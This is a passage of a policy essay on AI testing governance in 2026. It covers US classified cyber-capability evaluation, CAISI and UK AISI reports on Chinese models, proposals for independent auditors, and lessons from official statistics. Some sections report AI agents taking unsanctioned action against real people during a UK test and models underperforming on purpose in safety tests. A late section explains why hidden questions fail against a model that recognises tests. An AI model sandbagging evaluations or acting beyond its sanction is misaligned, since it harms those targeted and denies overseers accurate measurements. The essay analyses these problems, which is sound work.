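American states have also begun to legislate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations, but largely let them decide how to test.

A formal international standard might eventually settle more. Through its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes preliminary texts and collects comments on them before passing the texts to a standards body. In 2025 it released an outline for a zero draft on AI testing, intended as a framework that helps practitioners design tests for particular systems and fits with existing and future standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner, the IEC. The first full zero draft, released in July 2026, covered the documentation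 of AI models and data rather than AI testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

NIST took a similar approach in August, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026); TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own needs, so two organisations could follow it correctly and produce tests with nothing in common.

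The documentation draft is headed for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, where NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". Any resulting standard would be voluntary. In such a text, "shall" marks only what a company must do to claim conformity. A law or contract could make the standard binding by citing it.

Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a more direct legal effect, because a company that follows their officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Commission requested these standards in 2023, and the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The request mainly covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code until a recognised European standard covers their duties.

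## US government testing becomes classified, 2026

While NIST was writing public guidance on how to test AI models, the US government was making its own tests of the strongest models secret. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI, NIST's testing centre, examine their new models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI would do this in classified settings and would also study versions with reduced or no safeguards.

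CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. It did not have to publish them. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so some of the secrecy about American models predates 2026.

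The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website. The link returned an error, then redirected to CAISI's home page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Neither the department nor the companies explained why. The agreements may well have continued, but the public no longer had an official description of them.

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Chris Fall replaced him that month and stayed until July.

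### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a separate testing scheme, limited to cyber capability, which here means skill at attacking computer systems. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of cyber capability.
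2. The government sets a threshold on that test. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure.

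The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public release may come later. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. The phrase follows a sentence about setting the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering decisions on individual models. On that reading, the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

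The NSA also stands to gain from a lower threshold, which would bring more models into the scheme and give the agency early access to them. It is an intelligence agency, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the review period gives agencies time to examine a model for offensive as well as defensive uses. There is no evidence that the NSA has set the threshold with this in mind, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

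A model counts as covered once it reaches the threshold, but neither the threshold's level nor the method behind it is public. This matters most for models close to the threshold. Suppose a model reached it by completing a simulated attack in half of its attempts. A model that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts would count as covered, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31 to 83 percent. Its developer would want to know how many attempts the testers allowed and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer might learn this, but nobody else would.

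Crossing the threshold has mild consequences for now, because a developer can decline to take part. The administration has used stronger measures elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### A reported halt and two Chinese models

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI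 was already doing.

The pause was either short or partial. On 17 July CAISI released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable such model at its release, with general capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

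Fall resigned three days later. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI.

On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary finding on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

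| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that the model used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models but better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the network attack on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. It completed the network attack once in ten attempts, which is worrying because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. With so few attempts, though, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attacker.

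The two institutes were open about how preliminary the comparison was. CAISI combines tests on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

ratio of odds = 10<sup>(difference in points / 400)</sup>

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time. Kimi K3's score on this scale came from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run. Its score had a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because theirs came from more tasks.

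### An undisclosed framework and a new name

The order had set a deadline of 1 August for the classified test and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but did not release its text, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

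By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on its NIST page still includes "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the classified scheme did not formally replace the centre's work.

The centre was nevertheless moving closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might solve that problem, but it would put the testers closer to the people who decide AI policy,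 a year after Trump had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over figures he disliked.

In the autumn the centre published mainly guidance. It jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions, including restricting an agent's network access, notifying the government and sharing information about incidents publicly. In November the centre published the draft on uplift studies.

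| Released in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 assessment | Results for a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 assessment, with UK AISI | Preliminary results for a Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| 28 October | DualChem, with Scale AI | Benchmark, with results from the company |
| 24 November | Draft on uplift studies | Guidance |

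NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. According to FedScoop, Scale AI tested about 30 leading models on 600 chemistry questions for DualChem. It reported that the models were typically about 50 percent accurate and that the best reached 67 percent. The company published those figures itself and considers analysing them the government's job.

The centre's own assessments from this period concern Chinese models and include American models for comparison. Readers can learn how the centre thinks evaluators should run an uplift study, but not which American models, if any, have crossed the classified threshold.

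### Reasons for secrecy

Keeping questions secret guards against contamination, and Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for that reason. A worked solution to a cyber test may also be a usable attack, which is a strong argument for hiding tasks, solutions and transcripts.

Published results could also help attackers. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons. A report that named the kinds of attack a model does best, or the requests its safeguards fail to block, would save attackers some time. A single overall score would reveal much less, particularly for a released model that attackers can try for themselves.

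Secrecy also makes the threshold harder to game. A company that knew the exact level could train a model to score just below it and avoid the review. But companies that want to comply cannot plan for a limit they don't know, and must ask the government about each model.

None of this justifies hiding every score for an American model, and the government has not hidden them all. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2. CAISI published these after the reported halt, so it evidently thought scores of this kind were safe to release.

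The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems containing model details and threat data could become a target. Classification reduces the number of people with access, but the government would still have to protect this store of sensitive material from foreign spies.

### Objections from Congress and outside

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, supporting the NSA's role but asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Because his argument is about usefulness, it applies best to tests of models that businesses can already choose, and less well to tests of unreleased ones.

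Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August. He asked why officials had removed Burns and Fall, deleted the page about the testing agreements and blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration, however, described Fall's departure as a resignation from a temporary post.

Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment partly supports him, since it has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. That doesn't show whether CAISI withheld its results or never ran the tests. Either way, secrecy about American cyber tests could not explain the omission,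 because a censorship section would have covered a Chinese model's political content.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made the most detailed proposal. It accepted that the test would stay classified but objected that nobody outside the deciding agencies could catch their mistakes. It wanted research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to act as independent assessors. These centres do government-funded research, already have secure facilities, and face restrictions on outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

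This would add some time and cost, but it would separate the people who check the test from the person who applies it. However, the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies, but less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. A panel that included security-cleared reviewers from elsewhere would be more convincing.

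### Secret questions and public methods

As a compromise, the government could keep the test items secret but publish its method and let outsiders review it. Statistical agencies do something similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its formulas and sampling methods but keeps the prices it collects from each shop confidential. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation also keeps its test data hidden.

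CAISI had already done this in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI compared a public test, in which models fix reported bugs in real software, with PortBench, a private test in which they rewrite programs in another programming language.

| Model | Public test, SWE-Bench Verified | Private test, PortBench |
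|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. CAISI concluded that the model was significantly weaker than even Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Leaked answers could have raised GLM-5.2's public score, or PortBench could require a skill that it lacks, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. But the assessment describes the task, the scoring rule and the settings, and reports that CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly, so readers can judge much of the work without seeing the questions.

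Publishing results also lets outsiders notice inconsistencies. The GLM-5.2 assessment reported a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The Kimi K3 assessment, released six days later, reported 24 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark and did not explain the difference. The testers may have changed a setting. The gap is too small to affect conclusions about Kimi K3, but in a classified programme a similar gap could move a model across the threshold without outsiders knowing.

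The comparison with statistical agencies is limited because the AI test questions are secret. Statistical agencies protect the people who supply the data, but anyone can read their survey questions. Published methods cannot show whether secret questions are fair or cover the right skills, so someone outside the testing agency has to inspect them. Cleared reviewers therefore matter more here than they do for a price index. Statistical agencies also publish the final number, whereas the classified scheme may never release one.

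The government could still publish the skills that the cyber test covers, the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule, the margin of error and the reviewers' general conclusions without helping an attacker. The exact threshold is a harder case because of the risk of gaming. The government could keep the threshold secret but publish how often it is reviewed and who has to agree to a change.

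### Britain continues to publish

UK AISI still names the models it tests, including American ones. According to Digital Today, it reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on an average of 71.4 percent of the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulation called The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but no model completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems. In July UK AISI published results on how far downloadable models lagged behind in cyber capability and explained that its tasks have four difficulty levels.

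Britain publishes figures for the same American models, and attackers can read them, which weakens the case for the US government hiding its overall scores. This does not prove that releasing results is harmless, because nobody has measured whether attackers use them.

UK AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, and the institute published its findings and its response. The public would learn of a similar incident in the classified American programme only if an official, a company or a victim disclosed it.

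## Whether the history of statistics is a good guide for AI evaluation

People who want outside checks on AI tests have looked to car safety, drug trials, accounting and political science, and sometimes to official statistics. Some want to borrow a method of measurement, and others the institutions that got a method accepted. The difference matters because a method can work for AI even if nobody can reproduce those institutions.

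### Lessons from cars, medicines and political science

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines. Tests should reflect how a product performs in real use, researchers should keep revising what they measure, and lasting institutions should support the work. The car industry, for example, first blamed accidents on drivers, which led to driving lessons and laws against drunk driving. As accidents kept rising, attention moved to how well a car protects people in a crash. European rules later extended this protection to pedestrians and cyclists. The concept of car safety changed along with the tests, as the concept of temperature did in Chang's history of the thermometer.

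The argument assumes that testers eventually learn whether they were right. A regulator can compare crash tests with deaths on the road. Reports of heart inflammation after covid-19 vaccination led to a warning and a new dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI companies could collect similar evidence about products in everyday use, but by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. For rare and severe harms, such as help with a biological attack, testers need an answer before there are any incidents to learn from.

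*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that AI tests, like studies of democracy, try to measure abstract and contested concepts. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) adapts a procedure from political science in which researchers define a broad concept explicitly, turn the definition into a scoring method, and apply that method to actual cases.

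The definition of "skill at hacking" might be the ability to enter a company's network without alerting its defenders. The procedure might test this on 20 simulated networks, with a rule for what counts as an alert. A critic who says hacking also includes writing fraudulent emails disagrees with the definition, while one who says the simulated defenders are too weak disagrees with the procedure.

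Wallach and colleagues hope this separation will let more kinds of people join the debate over definitions. It probably would, but clear definitions don't guarantee agreement. The 2002 panel on the American consumer price index understood both possible aims of the index and still split over them. Writing definitions is also hard work, so Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues built two AI tools to help, which they describe in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026).

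### Direct borrowing from official statistics

OpenAI has used official statistics to choose tasks for an AI benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which cover most of the work activities that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. The benchmark therefore has an outside basis for its mix of tasks, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, a task's economic value is a poor guide to its danger, and OpenAI's own models compete on the test it built.

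*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) develops a quality-adjusted price index for AI services and cites research on hedonic price indexes. If a service costs the same as last year but is twice as good, its quality-adjusted price has halved. Someone must first decide that the service is twice as good, so the index depends on capability measurements and cannot settle disputes about them.

These two works borrow statistical tools but do not discuss how statisticians won acceptance for them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) draws on an institution instead, arguing that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, should learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because international AI summits do not put researchers at the centre. The panel assesses published research and does not compile an indicator, so it is a better model for reviewing evidence than for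 producing an indicator.

### Proposals for outside review

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* is the least specific proposal. It appears on an OECD website but gives only its authors' views. The roadmap recommends balancing common standards with local needs, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, tailoring tests to different companies, and consulting widely. It does not specify who should convene the work, pay for it or make the final decision. The revision of the national accounts also involved wide consultation, but the UN Statistical Commission had the authority to adopt the result.

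The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, mainly to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Fees from developers who opt in would pay for it. The federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president might be able to influence which auditors it chose.

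A third proposal, evals-consensus, would seek agreement among experts. Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, describe it as a preregistered protocol that uses the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports a systematic review that feeds into what is probably the same study, and warns that the review's focus on highly cited work may neglect newer ideas. The study can collect opinions without access to companies' models, but nobody has to follow its conclusions.

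The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, concentrates on the terms of access. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, goes further and asks companies to give outside evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and to let them publish their findings. Companies could remove material only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. These terms would have narrowed Anthropic's right to remove non-public information from METR's report on its research.

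The Forum's independence is in dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces Forum members' ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that AEF-1 overlooks evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps would be easy to close, though they don't prove that any evaluation was wrong.

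In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped set up NIST's testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues that the centre should publish some of its tests alongside the classified ones. Federal agencies could then require evidence from the public tests before buying an AI system. He cites as a precedent encryption products, which NIST has certified since 1995 and for which government purchasing created a market. He opposes a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a testing body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

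| Proposal | Convener | Funding | Access | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step roadmap | Not named | Not named | Not specified | None |
| Federal clearinghouse | US government | Optional fees from developers | Developers that opt in | Who can audit, and whom |
| evals-consensus | Researchers | Unclear | None needed | Recommended practices |
| Evaluator Forum's terms | Testing organisations | Must not depend on the findings | Same as senior staff | Conditions for a credible evaluation |
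| Public tests at NIST | NIST's testing centre | Congress | Teams working with developers | Evidence that federal buyers can require |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body | Leading AI companies | Models that companies volunteer, up to 30 days before release | Standards and test results |

Demand for auditors is growing before anyone has settled these questions. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois law requires audits from a profession that does not yet exist. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Singapore plans to certify private testing firms,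 according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### AI changes faster than review cycles

ICES tries to keep a fish stock's assessment method for three to five years, and the main editions of the SNA have come 15 to 25 years apart. Taylor says leading AI developers release new systems about every six months. Tidler and colleagues report an analysis of 60 AI benchmarks that found half of them saturated.

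A fixed test could quickly become useless. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the rate in METR's figures, they would grow about sevenfold in a year and 330-fold in three years. A test whose longest tasks took 12 hours at the start of a three-year cycle would need tasks of nearly 4,000 hours by the end, or about two years of a person's full-time work.

Statisticians' partial answer is to revise different parts of an indicator at different speeds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices every month, updates spending weights less often, and rarely changes its formulas. An AI institute could replace its tasks often but keep the same scoring rules, and test some models on both the old and new tasks to link the results. Taylor suggests also measuring during development, as chip makers check wafers at each stage of production.

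Adding new tasks to an AI test works only while they measure the same thing as the old ones. Nobody can quickly time several people on a two-year task, and open-ended work needs human judges. New skills may also matter before the reviewers add them. The American price index remained usable for years without mobile phones because people spent most of their money on other things, but if an AI test omits one new skill, that skill might be the most dangerous one.

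### The tested system can respond to the test

Unlike mackerel in a stock assessment, an AI model might change its behaviour to influence the result if it recognises that it is being tested. According to Tidler and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests.

People have always responded to official indicators, though. Greece misreported its deficit, and Argentina falsified its inflation rate. Inspections and independent data helped expose such problems. NIST's hidden test data offers some protection for AI evaluations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* links that programme to wider calls for tests that models cannot easily memorise or manipulate.

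Hidden questions are a weaker safeguard against a model that recognises tests in general, because it does not need to have seen the questions before. Independent data may not help either. Cavallo could expose Argentina's false index because the officials who produced it did not control supermarket websites. But a model that deliberately does badly on one test could do the same on another, and the two results would agree. Testers would need evidence that the model cannot influence, but methods for reading its internal activity are still uncertain, and records of real use are available only after release.

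### Developers control access

Taylor says that his team at NIST had neither the funding nor the access to work inside leading AI companies, and that this has not changed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers considerable discretion.

Eurostat's history gives some reason for optimism, because after the Greek crisis EU governments gave it powers of inspection that they had earlier refused. Something similar may happen with AI. The EU's AI Act refers to access through online interfaces and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draft rules would specify that this covers model weights, the systems that host the model, and every level of access a company gives its employees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and testers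 who have them can examine the model more closely than an ordinary user can.

But Eurostat gained its power only after the damage, and a comparable crisis with AI could be much worse. The other euro countries had also lent Greece money, which gave them a direct reason to demand reliable accounts. AI companies have less reason to agree to mutual inspections. Most private evaluators will still depend on invitations, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop them from softening a report to be invited back. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors would reduce this pressure among its participants, but companies could stay out.

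### There is no agreed theory of capability

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Tidler and colleagues summarise one explanation, which treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass. Glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, but measuring how fragile it is requires knowing which kinds of impact break it. On this view, a benchmark score means little until researchers know which features of a situation cause a model to succeed or fail.

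People adopted the older indicators without first agreeing on a theory. Regnault compared thermometers before physicists had developed the modern theory of heat, and the statisticians of 1944 agreed on national accounts without answering Kuznets's objections. Governments could likewise define a capability by convention, as the score on a named test with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed amount of computing. Companies would then know what a rule based on that score meant, even if philosophers still disagreed about capability.

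The weakness of this answer is that a convention suits some uses better than others. EU countries use national income to divide contributions to the EU budget, and an imperfect definition can still divide them tolerably if everyone applies it the same way. But a safety threshold has to predict harm. If the test misses an important skill, every company could follow the rule and still release a dangerous model. Fisheries are a closer comparison, because a fish stock can collapse regardless of the official estimate, as Canada's northern cod did.

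### The selection problem

Price indices, national accounts and fish stock assessments all became settled, so they cannot show how often outside review succeeds. Suppose nine disputed indicators became settled after review. The success rate would be 75 percent if reviewers had examined 12 indicators and 10 percent if they had examined 90, but a historian who studied only the nine could not tell which. To judge whether review helped, the historian would also need to know how often disputed indicators became settled without it.

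The comparison with product safety has the same problem, because Weidinger and colleagues take their lessons mainly from systems that eventually worked. The Federation of American Scientists cites the independent board that now oversees company auditors in the United States, but Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite having an outside auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Enron to argue that auditors should not depend financially on the companies they check. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would loosen an assessor's tie to any single company but not to the industry as a whole.

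The failures in the historical cases are better evidence than the indicators' survival alone. Argentina's price index lost its users' trust after the government took over the agency that compiled it. Britain's Retail Prices Index kept a faulty formula that expert reviewers had rejected twice. These episodes show what can happen when a statistical agency loses its independence or when reviewers cannot enforce their advice. But governments badly needed these indicators, whereas no AI benchmark is yet that hard to replace, and a government usually has a reason to repair a number on which its pensions or taxes depend.

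The effect of reviews is also hard to separate from the effect of an indicator's importance. Frances Perkins sought a review of the cost-of-living index in 1943 because wages already depended on it. Important indicators may be more likely both to be reviewed and to stay in use, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were.

A fairer test would follow every indicator that governments commissioned in a given period, including those they later abandoned. The analysis of 60 AI benchmarks comes closer to this than the historical cases because it counts failures as well as successes. It found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated, and that keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent saturation. But it covers only how long tests remain useful and does not examine how often review bodies win acceptance for them.
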